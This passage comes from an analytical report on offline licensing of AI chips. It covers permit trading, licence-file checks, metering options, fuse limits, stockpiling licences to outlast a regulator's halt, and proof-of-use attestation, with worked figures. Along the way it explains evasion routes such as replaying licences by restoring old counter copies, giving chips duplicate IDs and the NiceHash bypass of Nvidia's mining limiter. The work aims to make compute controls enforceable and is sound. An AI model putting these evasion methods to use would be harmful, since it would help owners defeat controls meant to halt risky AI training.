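Over two years the developers use 12 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the total the regulator issued permits for. But in the second year they use 40 per cent more than that year's allocation, and A's run is more than twice the size its yearly permit would have allowed.

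A ban on saving permits would not solve this. If B and C sold A all their permits for the second year, A could train with 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations without any savings. Chip supply also limits a run, since 50,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about eight and a half months for A's run of 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A could shorten that by renting the chips that B and C no longer needed. To control the size of a run, the regulator would need a separate rule that applied however many permits a developer bought, such as required approval for each run above a threshold. It would also have to detect developers who split a large run into smaller ones.

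Even that rule would control risk only roughly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk and advises against using compute thresholds to decide directly what risk is acceptable. Saving permits makes the proxy worse because better algorithms let developers do more with each operation, whereas a saved ton of sulphur dioxide is still a ton when a power plant emits it years later. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a developer who saved a permit for 10<sup>26</sup> operations for two years could train a system that would have needed 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the regulator issued the permit. The regulator could compensate by reducing saved permits at the same rate, if it could measure that rate.

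### From a permit to licences for particular chips

To make a tradable permit enforceable, the issuer would have to convert a company's permit balance into licences for particular chips. The proposals above do not explain how, but the issuer could use ordinary account-keeping.

The cloud company in the earlier example has 10,000 chips and a permit for 60 million chip-hours a year. By September it has drawn 45 million as chip licences and agrees to sell 10 million of the remaining 15 million to another company. The issuer checks the balance, then subtracts 10 million from the seller's account and adds it to the buyer's in a single step, so that the companies cannot use the same hours twice. The seller has 5 million left to draw. The sale need not require case-by-case approval, unlike the transfer of an export licence.

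The buyer then asks for licences for chips registered in its name. The issuer subtracts each licence from the buyer's balance before signing it and refuses any request that exceeds the balance. A licence of the size in Petrie's example covers about 139 chip-hours, so the purchase is enough for 72,000 licences. Spread over 10,000 chips, they would last almost six weeks.

The issuer also needs an exchange rate between chips. If the buyer's chips were four times as fast as the seller's, 10 million chip-hours would provide four times as much computing after the sale. Larsen and Dean would convert chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. If the seller used H100s, the buyer would then get only 2.5 million hours on its faster chips. If permits were measured in operations, the issuer would also have to assume how efficiently the buyer used its chips. Assuming they always ran at peak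 speed would be simple and cautious, but a company running at 40 per cent of peak could perform only 40 per cent of the operations its permits allowed.

The issuer would need proof from the chip before refunding the 45 million chip-hours the seller has already drawn and letting the seller sell those too. Without that proof, the seller might hand back a licence file and keep a copy, or hand back a file the chip has already redeemed.

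The issuer can see an account balance exactly and freeze it immediately, but it cannot recall a signed licence file that a chip will accept offline. It could therefore let companies save permits in their accounts for years but give them licences for only four weeks' work at a time. For 10,000 chips running continuously, four weeks' work is about 6.7 million chip-hours, compared with 60 million if the company drew its whole permit in January. The smaller figure caps the unused licences a company can hold only if its chips use up each batch before the next one arrives, and the issuer cannot tell from the accounts whether they have.

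## How a chip spends a licence

A chip under offline licensing may have no connection to the issuer, so its own firmware and circuits have to check each licence, keep count of the work still allowed and stop the chip when none is left. Petrie's 2024 design gives the fullest account of how this could work, but it has not been built. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and judged on-chip counting of work to be plausible, but noted that it had no working prototypes.

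### The licence file and its four checks

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file that specifies the chip it is for, its own licence number and how many clock cycles it allows. The issuer signs this information with a private key. Before accepting the file, the chip makes one check on each part.

| Part of the file | What the chip checks | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | It matches the chip's own ID | Using one licence on many chips |
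| Licence ID | It is higher than the ID of any licence the chip has redeemed | Using one licence twice |
| Number of clock cycles | It is reasonable, for example not negative | Adding an absurd amount to the allowance |
| Signature | It fits the rest of the file and the issuer's public key | Forging or editing a licence |

A negative number of cycles is a problem because badly written software can treat it as a very large positive number. The issuer's public key is part of the firmware, so if an owner replaced the key, secure boot would stop the chip from starting.

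Petrie's licence file contains no date, so an unused licence stays valid until the chip redeems one with a higher number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines a similar firmware licence, with an expiry date, for current chips.

To get licences, the owner collects the chips' device IDs and sends them to the issuer, by email in the simplest case. Say that one of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example has already redeemed licence 11, and its owner now loads licence 12, which allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. The process then runs as follows:

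1. The chip starts and verifies the manufacturer's signature on its firmware.
2. The firmware searches the chip's permanent memory for a licence that passes all four checks. If there is none, the chip gives an error message and refuses to compute.
3. The firmware finds licence 12 and records that number in protected memory. From now on the chip will reject licences 1 to 12.
4. The firmware adds 10<sup>15</sup> cycles to the allowance, and the chip works normally.
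5. The meter reduces the allowance as the chip's clock ticks.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware returns to step 2.

The firmware has to record the licence's number (step 3) before it adds the cycles (step 4). If it added the cycles first, an owner who interrupted it before it recorded the number could load the same licence again. In Petrie's order, the owner loses the licence if the firmware is interrupted between the two steps.

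Licence 12 lasts about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days, at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible average for a busy H100. If 10,000 chips started such licences at different times, a licence would run out about once a minute. The chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so one halted chip can hold up the rest. Petrie therefore suggests that each chip should be able to store several licences and move on to the next without a pause, although this also lets the owner save them up.

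The halt in step 6 is what the RAND paper called the throttling action, the third part of its scheme after the licence and the meter. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip without a licence could instead run at a reduced level or lose a single ability, such as moving data to and from memory. A throttling action that cut only the links between chips would obstruct large training runs but leave each chip usable for small jobs. In each case, the firmware has to compare the meter with the allowance often enough to act in time. Petrie suggests building this comparison into operations that the chip must perform frequently and that an owner would find hard to disable.

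### What the meter could count

The RAND paper listed several quantities that a chip could meter, including clock cycles, arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, energy and time. They differ in how well they track the work a regulator cares about and in how quickly an idle chip uses up its licence. The idle rate affects whether an owner can make a licence last by leaving chips unused.

AI chips are idle much of the time. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues monitored 756 Nvidia GPUs at a university for 31 days (*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, 2026). During jobs that lasted at least two hours, the chips spent 24 per cent of their time with no program loaded. They spent another 15 per cent with a program loaded but almost no activity, often because the program was waiting for data.

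A chip's clock runs at very different speeds in these two kinds of idleness. Vadari (2026) found in *The Model Parking Tax* that an H100 with no program loaded ran its clock at 345 million cycles a second and drew about 72 watts. Once a program had opened a session on the chip, the clock rose to 1.98 billion cycles a second and the power to about 122 watts, even though the program was doing nothing. Nvidia designed its chips to do this so that they could respond quickly to the next request. The newer B200's clock rises in the same way, from 120 million to 1.965 billion cycles a second.

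The following table uses Vadari's H100 measurements to estimate how fast a chip would use up each kind of licence. The percentages compare an idle chip with one running at 1.98 billion cycles a second and drawing its rated power of 700 watts.

| Meter | Switched off | On, no program loaded | On, program loaded but idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | None | 17% | 100% |
| Arithmetic operations | None | Almost none | Almost none |
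| Memory traffic | None | Almost none | Almost none |
| Energy | None | 10% | 17% |
| Time switched on | None | 100% | 100% |
| Calendar time | 100% | 100% | 100% |

**Clock cycles.** Petrie chose clock cycles partly because every AI chip can count them. Most chips also have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. A licence for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles would last an H100 about 34 days with no program loaded, but less than six days with a program loaded but idle. The idle program could use up the licence faster than real work would, because chips often slow their clocks under heavy load to stay within their power limit.

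The owner has some control over this. Vadari tested a driver setting, introduced in late 2025, that removed nearly all the extra power an idle program caused. If the setting works by lowering the clock speed, it would also make a cycle licence last longer. These figures assume that the meter counts cycles of the clock that drives the chip's arithmetic circuits, but Petrie does not specify which clock to use. A meter on a fixed-speed clock would only measure time.

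A licence can be measured in arithmetic operations, the unit closest to those used for thresholds in AI rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a global "pause button", would measure licences this way. A licence for 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations would last an H100 a week at 40 per cent of its peak speed and less than three days at full speed. An idle chip would use up almost none of it, so an owner could keep the licence for years without switching the chip off.

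The meter would also need rules for different kinds of arithmetic. AI chips have separate circuits for whole numbers and for numbers with a fractional part, and both can run neural networks. If the meter counted only one kind, developers could move work to the other. The issuer would have to decide whether an operation on 8-bit numbers uses as much of the licence as one on 16-bit numbers. TPP, the unit in US export controls, already adjusts for the number of bits.

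**Memory traffic.** A meter on the connection between the chip and its memory would count the bytes that pass through it. To answer a single user, a chip has to fetch most of a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and may perform only a couple of operations with each. In training, it can use each weight it fetches on thousands of words at once. A licence measured in bytes would therefore allow far more arithmetic for training than for answering a single user, although training is usually what regulators most want to limit.

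If a licence were counted in energy, a week at an H100's rated power would come to about 118 kilowatt-hours. That would last 68 days on a chip with no program loaded and 40 days on one with an idle program. Newer chips do more computing with the same energy, so the issuer would need a different conversion from energy to computing for each model. Existing sensors may also miss short bursts of work. Vadari cites research showing that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool samples a chip's power for only about a quarter of its running time, though that is enough to measure a steady idle level.

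If a licence were measured by how long the chip is switched on, it would run down at the same rate whether the chip was busy or idle, and the owner could pause it only by turning the chip off. A licence measured in calendar time would run down even while the chip was off, but this would require a trustworthy clock that works without mains power.

Lei and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much of a licence idle chips could consume. In the university jobs, chips were idle for 39 per cent of the time, and idleness accounted for 17 per cent of the energy. If all the chips had run at the H100's clock speeds, idleness would have taken about 24 per cent of the clock cycles. Idle chips would have performed almost no arithmetic operations. An issuer who wanted licences to run down even when chips did no useful work would therefore prefer to count time or cycles, while a company that wanted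 only useful work to use up its licence would prefer to count operations.

A chip could use several of these meters together. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, and adapting them would probably be cheapest. But Nvidia provides them to help programmers find faults and improve performance, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset them. A licensing meter would have to be beyond the owner's control and reset only in permitted circumstances, such as when the chip redeems a new licence.

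### Preventing a second use

The licence number stops an owner from using a file twice only if the chip reliably remembers the highest number it has accepted. Ordinary flash memory, the kind in USB sticks, is not enough, because an owner can often rewrite it from outside the chip. Signing the record would let the chip detect edits, but not the return of an old copy. The owner could copy the signed record when it showed licence 11, redeem licence 12, and then put the old copy back. The signature would still be valid, and the chip would accept licence 12 again.

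Petrie prefers a monotonic counter made of fuses, which cannot be returned to an earlier state. The scheme already needs one to block old firmware. An attacker who could reset the firmware counter could load firmware without licensing, so using the same kind of counter for licences adds no new weak point.

The device ID needs similar protection. If owners could change it, they could give thousands of chips the same ID and run them all on one licence. For a chip with no suitable ID, Petrie suggests generating a random one and storing it in protected memory. Owners must still be able to read the ID, because they need it to request licences.

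Because the chip accepts only rising licence numbers, the order of use also matters. If the owner loads licence 14 before 12 and 13, the chip will reject both earlier licences from then on. The issuer's ledger will still list them as outstanding until someone reports the mistake. A chip whose highest number is 14 may therefore have done less than 14 licences' worth of work.

If a chip has no protected memory to spare, Petrie suggests having it instead request permission each time it starts, with a nonce in each request. The chip then doesn't need to remember past licences, but every restart depends on a reply from the issuer.

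### How many licences a chip can remember

Fuses take up space, and a chip has few unused ones. Petrie guesses that an AI chip might have tens or hundreds, and says that public documents do not show how many the H100 has left. The chip must burn at least one more fuse for each new licence, because it cannot reset a burned fuse to write a new number. A hundred fuses can therefore record at most 100 licences, whatever encoding engineers use.

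A chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years would need each licence to last at least 18 days, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles at 1.7 billion cycles a second. If the issuer instead used Petrie's example of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles per licence, a chip in constant use would run out of fuses in less than two years, and no further licence could make it work.

| Spare fuses | Shortest licence for a five-year life | Clock cycles at 1.7 billion a second |
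|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days | 8.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 300 | 6 days | 0.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

These are minimum lengths. If engineers used two fuses for each count in case one failed, a chip with 100 fuses would need licences of at least 36 days. The issuer would also have to number each chip's licences separately. If all 10,000 chips shared one sequence, a chip's next licence might have a number thousands higher than its last, and 100 fuses could not record the jump.

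The limit on fuses conflicts with the aim of halting chips quickly. The issuer might want licences that last only a day, so that chips would stop soon after the issuer refused to sign more, but a chip with 100 fuses would then work for little more than three months. Licences this small need a different kind of protected memory, or a design that does not store a record of past licences.

### Why switching the chip off wastes the remaining allowance

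The chip has to update its allowance continually as it works, and fuses cannot store a value that keeps changing. Petrie's minimal design therefore keeps the allowance in ordinary working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The chip still has its record of the licence number after a restart, but it has lost the remaining cycles, so it needs a new licence even if it had used only an hour of the previous one.

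Starting the allowance from zero prevents the owner from restoring a copy from when it was full, which might be possible if the firmware saved the remaining allowance in flash memory. Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), also starts from zero.

Honest owners could lose many licensed hours. If the power failed across the 10,000-chip data centre when the chips were, on average, halfway through licences of 6.8 days, the company would lose about 820,000 chip-hours. With licences of 18 days, it would lose about 2.2 million, or nearly 4 per cent of its yearly permit for 60 million. The issuer's ledger would record those hours as issued, although no chip had used them. If the company asked for replacements, the issuer would need a way to confirm that the chips had lost power.

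Restarts also burn fuses. A chip turned off once a week would need at least one new licence a week, so 100 fuses would last less than two years even if each licence were large enough for a month. Owners would have good reason to keep chips running between jobs, even though each idle chip would draw 72 watts or more.

O'Gara and colleagues describe ways to preserve a chip's usage count without letting owners cheat. Flash memory is slow and wears out with repeated writing, so the chip could copy the count to protected flash every hour instead of saving every change. A capacitor, which holds a small electric charge, could supply enough power to save the latest value during a power cut. Without one, the chip could round the recorded use up each time it started, so the owner would lose at most an hour of licensed use per restart. Hourly copies would mean about 44,000 writes in five years, which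 could wear out some kinds of flash if the chip always used the same cells, but it could spread the writes over many.

### Commercial licences for hardware

Companies have sold products with many of these features. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which applied to Intel's Xeon server processors, as a licensing system already in commercial use. According to Intel, customers could pay once to activate a processor feature, such as circuits that speed up data movement, or pay according to use.

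The licence file that Intel (2022) documented is much like Petrie's. It contains a unique licence ID, the processor's own number, a list of features and a code showing whether the licence is permanent or metered. The processor stores a count of licences that only goes up, and it warns the owner when its licence memory has used 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the updates it can take. Its main meter counts the time the processor has been switched on, normally in seconds, and other counters track individual features. The processor can also sign a report on the contents of its licence and meter memory.

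Intel's scheme thus had most of the parts Petrie's design requires, in processors that customers could buy. But its meter counted up use so that a supplier could bill for it, whereas Petrie's counts down and stops the chip when the licence runs out. An Intel customer who bought no licence still had a working processor without the extra features. Intel seems to have given up on the scheme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*, the company archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website.

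Cisco's "License Reservation", for network equipment that customers keep disconnected from outside networks, is a closer parallel to the exchange of files between owner and issuer. The device produces a request code containing its identity and a sequence number. The customer types this code into Cisco's website, which sets aside licences from the customer's account and returns a signed authorisation file to load into the device.

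Cisco can also take licences back. The customer cancels the reservation on the device, which then produces a signed return code. When the customer enters this code on the website, Cisco makes the licences available for other devices. An issuer of compute permits would need similar proof before refunding chip-hours that a company had already drawn. The chip would also have to report how much of its licence was left, because a chip licence covers an amount of work, while a Cisco reservation only gives permission to use a feature.

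Cisco's process would need more automation to work for AI chips. Cisco recommends that customers with more than about 30 devices use a local licence server instead, because copying codes by hand takes too much effort. The data centre in the example would have to handle about 10,000 files every week.

Cisco also uses device licences to comply with US export controls. Some products keep strong encryption turned off until the customer installs a device-specific authorisation key, which Cisco issues after checking the customer. A company has already used a file on the device, then, to enforce a government's restrictions after a sale. However, the key unlocks one function and does not limit how much the customer uses it.

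Neither scheme provides much evidence about owners determined to cheat. Most Cisco products take no action if the customer has too few licences, and Cisco expects the customer to correct the shortfall. Its customers have contracts to honour and want support and updates, as did Intel's. A government cut off from new AI licences might have no such relationship to protect and could attack the chips physically in its own laboratories.

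Nvidia's attempt to restrict cryptocurrency mining is a better test of how such limits hold up against hostile owners. In February 2021 Nvidia announced that a new gaming GPU would detect Ethereum mining and halve the mining speed. The limit relied on checks between the chip, its firmware and the driver software. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Petrie expects licensing firmware to be simpler to write, because it would not have to recognise what a chip was being used for. He estimates that a first version would take three months and a more robust one six. Those estimates cover only writing the firmware, and owners may keep looking for flaws long after its release, as happened with the mining limit.

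## How saved licences could outlast a halt

An owner could keep its chips running for longer after the issuer stopped signing licences by saving some beforehand, without breaking the scheme's rules or finding a flaw in the firmware. Petrie covers this "license stockpiling" in two sentences, and notes that regulators could make it harder by requiring proof of use before granting more licences. The rest of the analysis here is derived from Petrie's design.

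### What counts as saved

A chip's stockpile is the permission the issuer has granted it, minus the permission it has used and any that has become void:

*S* = *I* − *U* − *V*

*I* is the total permission issued for the chip, *U* is the permission the chip has used, and *V* is the permission that has become void, meaning nobody can use it any more. All three are measured in the licence's unit, such as clock cycles or weeks of running. Power cuts and licences loaded out of order make permission void. If a chip breaks, all its unused permission becomes void, because no other chip will accept its licences. The issuer knows *I* exactly from its ledger, but *U* and most of *V* depend on events inside the owner's building.

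The stockpile (*S*) consists of licence files that the chip has not yet redeemed (*F*) and the allowance left on the chip (*A*), so *S* = *F* + *A*. Suppose a chip has received 52 weekly licences and is halfway through number 39, with numbers 40 to 52 on a disk. Its stockpile is 13 weeks in files plus half a week on the chip, or 13.5 weeks. If the power fails, the half week becomes void and 13 weeks remain. Redeeming the next file moves a week from the disk to the chip without changing the total.

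Saving licences as files is safer for an owner than building up allowance on the chip, because the owner can keep backup copies and leave undated licences like Petrie's on a disk for years. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip never holds more than one licence's worth of allowance, because it looks for a new licence only when it starts up or runs out. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each valid licence adds to the allowance, so a chip that stayed on could build up several weeks' permission.

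The choice of meter affects only how a chip uses up its allowance. Even a meter that counted calendar time would not use up a licence file that no chip had redeemed.

### From the decision to the halt

The issuer can stop a distant chip by refusing to renew its permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for AI chips with tamper-resistant supervisory processors, calls this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. *Embedded Off-Switches* similarly argues that chips should stop by default, because nobody can reliably signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

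For the same reason, the issuer could not cancel saved licences remotely. It could announce that licences 40 to 52 were no longer valid, but the owner would not have to pass the message on. A new licence numbered 53 would void all the earlier ones, but only if the owner chose to load it.

A refusal to renew has no effect on a chip that still has permission. If the chip has 13 weeks of valid licences, it works on the day after the decision exactly as it did on the day before. The delay between the decision and the halt is therefore the stockpile divided by the rate at which the chip uses it:

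*D* = *S* ÷ *r*

Here *r* is the share of time the chip runs. Thirteen weeks of saved licences last 13 weeks if the chip runs continuously, and a little over 17 if it runs three quarters of the time. The owner could also store the licences and use them two years later. So the stockpile limits how much computing can follow a halt, but if the licences are undated, the issuer can't say by what date that computing will end.

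*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" that works even on chips already in use. The paper does not address the licences owners already hold, and the pause would begin only when those ran out.

A government that controls a data centre could shut it down more quickly by disconnecting its main and backup power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this as an emergency shutdown, which outsiders could probably confirm from the site's power draw. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to keep their AI chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors could presumably see whether the machines were running. Saved licences matter most where nobody can send an inspector or cut the power, which is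 also where a regulator would most need the chips to stop by themselves. This could happen if smugglers have moved the chips or the host government supports their owner.

### Thirteen weeks on 100,000 chips

Suppose the issuer sends a chip one licence a week for a year, and each licence lets the chip run for a week. The owner has less work than it expected, so it runs the chip for only three weeks in every four. By the end of the year, the owner has received 52 licences, used 39 and saved 13.

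This assumes that the owner always loads the lowest-numbered file and switches the chip off only between licences. An owner who loaded the newest file each time would save nothing. If the owner left the chip on during the idle weeks, a clock-cycle meter would keep counting at the H100's idle speeds. The 13 weeks of saved licences would then shrink to about 11 with no program loaded, and to almost nothing with an idle program loaded.

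O'Gara and colleagues write that leading developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. If a developer had 100,000 chips and saved 13 weeks on each, it would have 218 million chip-hours, or 7.9 million seconds per chip. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, which is 40 per cent of an H100's peak, that comes to

100,000 × 7.9 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

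This is about three times the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order, a figure California also used in its 2025 law on frontier AI. It is about 30 times the 10<sup>25</sup> operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A developer could therefore start and finish training a model that regulators would class as high-risk after the issuer had decided to stop such work.

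The stockpile in the example is small compared with the largest training runs projected for the end of 2026. The research group Epoch AI put the training of Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and O'Gara and colleagues cite growth in the largest runs of more than fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would need between 3 and 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about ten times the stockpile. But a developer with ten times the capacity that saved the same share of its licences would also have ten times the stockpile. A developer could also use saved licences to finish a run that was under way when the halt came, instead of starting a new one.

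The figure of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> also depends on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. If the chips ran at peak speed, which no real training run reaches, the total would be nearly 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

### Saved licences add time, not speed

Because each licence fits only one chip, an owner cannot pool the licences saved for 100,000 chips and use them on a few, or transfer them to faster chips. A chip also cannot use two licences at once. After the halt, the owner can therefore keep running the same hardware at the same speed until the saved licences run out.

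The number of chips the owner can run afterwards depends on how it saved the licences. Each of the three cases in this table leaves the owner with a total of 1.3 million chip-weeks, or about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| Use of 100,000 chips in the year before the halt | Chips that can run afterwards | For how long | Time to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ran three weeks in four | 100,000 | 13 weeks | 29 days |
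| Half ran all year, half ran every other week | 50,000 | 26 weeks | 58 days |
| 75,000 ran all year, 25,000 never ran | 25,000 | 52 weeks | 116 days |

A large training run needs many chips working together, so the first case is the most useful to a developer in a hurry. In the last case, the owner can run a smaller cluster for a full year, which might suit a government that wanted to maintain AI services or continue research at a slower pace.

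A developer can combine tradable compute permits by buying them, but to combine chip licences it would have to buy or rent the chips they belong to. Moving thousands of chips is harder to hide than transferring files, although renting the chips over a network would leave fewer traces.

Deliberate saving is also expensive. If a chip-hour rents for $2, an owner with enough customers to fill its chips would give up about $437 million to save the 218 million chip-hours, though saving would cost almost nothing if the chips would have been idle anyway. Buying 25,000 chips at $30,000 each just to collect their licences would cost $750 million. A company would be unlikely to pay this much for protection against a halt that might never come, but a government that feared losing access to computing might.

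Extra time could be valuable even without extra speed. If most developers stopped when the issuer told them to, a developer with 13 weeks of saved licences could keep working for three months while its competitors' chips sat idle.

### Why honest owners need a reserve

An owner with no spare licences needs the issuer to answer every request on time. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends licences that last long enough, such as days, to restore a failed connection between chips and issuer by other means. In the worst case, someone might have to carry storage devices to the site by hand. The paper also considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the issuer's signing keys. Chips without a reserve would then stop almost immediately, even if their owners had obeyed the law.

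For security reasons, some data centres have no outside connection. *Toward a Global Regime* notes that licensing could still work there, with licences delivered on physical media. If a courier came once a month, each chip would need at least a month's licences after every visit, and more in case the courier was late.

Data centres would need spare licences for another reason under Petrie's minimal design. Without at least one unused licence file per chip, a power cut of a few seconds could wipe out the allowances and stop a data centre until the issuer replied. Planned maintenance has the same effect if engineers cannot time it for the end of a licence.

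Demand for computing also varies. The cloud company in the earlier examples has a permit for about two thirds of its capacity, so to run every chip through a busy quarter, it must use less in a quiet one. It could save the unused allowance in its permit account, which the issuer can freeze, unless the issuer automatically sent out the permit as equal weekly licences.

A regulator cannot allow these reserves while forbidding stockpiles, because both consist of the same saved licences. A chip that can run for four weeks while the issuer's servers are down can also run for four weeks after the issuer has refused to renew, since in both cases it has valid licences and receives no new ones. The difference is whether the owner switches the chips off when ordered to, as an honest owner would.

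The issuer could therefore allow larger reserves of saved licences to owners that it trusted or that a court could punish. It would have to choose these owners before any emergency, and guess which companies would still obey a halt if their own government told them to carry on.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers a partial solution. A chip whose licence had run out could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that still allowed small clusters, or particular models that authorities had approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model without a reserve, and the issuer could keep reserves for unrestricted work small. This would require much more capable hardware than Petrie's firmware does. The proposal also warns that designers could not reliably fix a loophole in the baseline rules later, and that an approved model might prove dangerous after release.

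### Licence size and the speed of a halt

O'Gara and colleagues list licence size as an open research question and note that smaller licences must be renewed more often. Petrie would set the number of licences per chip to limit owners' paperwork while ensuring that chips can still be halted in an emergency. A simple model shows how far these two aims conflict.

Suppose a chip runs continuously on licences that each last a time *L*. The owner keeps *k* spare files and receives a new one whenever the chip starts on a spare. The chip then always has between *kL* and (*k* + 1)*L* of permission left, so a halt takes that long to stop it. To keep the chip running through an interruption in deliveries of length *O*, the owner needs *kL* to be at least *O*. A halt can therefore take as long as (*k* + 1)*L*, which is at least *O* + *L*.

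Shorter licences reduce *L*, the length of each licence, but not *O*, the time a site must be able to run without contact. If a site must survive a week without contact, it could hold one spare weekly licence per chip, and its chips could then run for up to 14 days after a halt. With seven spare daily licences per chip, they could run for up to eight days. With hourly licences, they could still run for just over a week.

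The next table assumes 100,000 chips with one spare licence each, at the same 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The last column applies Petrie's limit of at least one fuse per licence.

| Each licence lasts | A halt takes | Most operations after the decision | Files per year | 100 fuses last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1–2 days | 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 36.5 million | 100 days |
| 1 week | 1–2 weeks | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.2 million | 1.9 years |
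| 4 weeks | 4–8 weeks | 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.3 million | 7.7 years |
| 13 weeks | 13–26 weeks | 6.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 400,000 | 25 years |

With weekly licences, a fleet of this size could perform fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations after a decision to halt, but a chip that records its licences in 100 fuses would run out of fuses within two years. Four-week licences would make the fuses last longer and be more convenient for owners, but they would leave enough time for a training run of nearly 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

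Other systems have made similar choices. Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, limits them to 90 days. *Atlas* (2026), a system that gives such certificates to internet-connected devices, starts renewing them 30 days before they expire. If renewals stopped without warning, a device would have between 30 and 90 days left on its certificate. The 30-day margin protects the device against a failed connection, but it would also delay an issuer trying to cut the device off by refusing to renew.

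In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that a chip's rules should at first remain valid for a short period, such as a month, before the owner has to install an update. They suggest a longer period as the firmware becomes more stable, or a shorter one if AI is advancing quickly. An issuer could adjust licence sizes in the same way, but a reduction would apply only to new licences. Owners would keep the larger licences they already had, so the issuer would have to make any reduction well before it needed a fast halt.

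*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme with almost no reserve. A radio in the chip's package takes part in repeated location checks, and each successful check earns the chip a short "lease". The chip stops when its lease runs out and resumes after the next successful check. An owner could not keep the chip running by cutting the radio link, but a fault in the link would also stop an honest owner's chip once the lease ran out. The paper leaves the length of the lease to whoever deploys the system.

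The delays in the table for chip licences hold only if the chips run all the time. If the issuer sent a one-day licence every day to a chip that ran three days in four, the owner would have 91 unused licences after a year, enough to run the chip for 13 weeks, the same as with weekly licences. Smaller licences make a halt take effect sooner only if the issuer can also stop unused ones from accumulating, either by checking how many the chip has used before signing more or by making old ones expire.

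## Proof of use before new licences are issued

An issuer can stop unused licences from piling up by asking for evidence of use before it grants more. Petrie briefly suggests that regulators could require this evidence as a device attestation, a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its existing licences. In a table of security features, Petrie rates this kind of attestation "medium" in importance and reserves "high" for features that stop owners from defeating the scheme outright, such as firmware they cannot replace and memory they cannot easily rewrite.

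The rating makes sense for export controls, which were Petrie's main concern, because a smuggled chip with saved licences still stops eventually. A regulator who might have to halt training within weeks would need a limit on saving licences just as much as it would need the features rated "high". Without that limit, owners could keep their chips running for months without breaking a rule.

Other proposals would make permission depend on different evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes granting some licences only to developers who have passed an audit, and Rajaraman and colleagues propose granting a lease only after a location check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that renewal could depend on chips reporting their activity or location. The proposal closest to Petrie's idea is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker,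 Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Chips would produce signed certificates describing the work they had done and count how many they had produced. In one version, a chip would lose some of its functions unless the inspecting party confirmed receiving the certificates.

### The exchange between issuer and chip

Petrie does not say what the report should contain or how many licences the issuer should then grant. The version described here, the ledger and the limits that follow from it are inferences from Petrie's design.

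1. The owner asks for another licence for a particular chip, and the issuer replies with a nonce.
2. The owner passes the nonce to the chip, over a network or on a storage device.
3. The chip puts the nonce in a report with its device ID, its firmware version, the highest licence ID it has redeemed and its remaining allowance. It signs the report with its private key.
4. The owner sends the report to the issuer.
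5. The issuer checks the signature against the chip's public key, and checks that the nonce and firmware version are right.
6. The issuer enters the two licence figures in its ledger and works out how much permission the chip could still use.
7. If that is far enough below a fixed ceiling, the issuer records a new licence in the ledger, signs it and sends it.

Much of this would need little new infrastructure. Petrie already wanted chips to send a signed report confirming that owners had locked out old firmware, and expected the manufacturer to keep a record of each chip's public key. The report would need two more fields, for the licence number and the allowance. It would still have to include the firmware version, because a chip running older firmware might have no meter.

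In step 7, the issuer records the licence before sending it so that an owner who makes two requests at once can't get two licences for the same gap under the ceiling. If a file goes missing on the way, the issuer can safely send it again, because the chip will redeem it only once.

Each report is a few hundred bytes, so a full set from the 10,000-chip data centre would come to a few megabytes. A courier could carry that out of a building with no outside connection.

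### What the highest licence number shows

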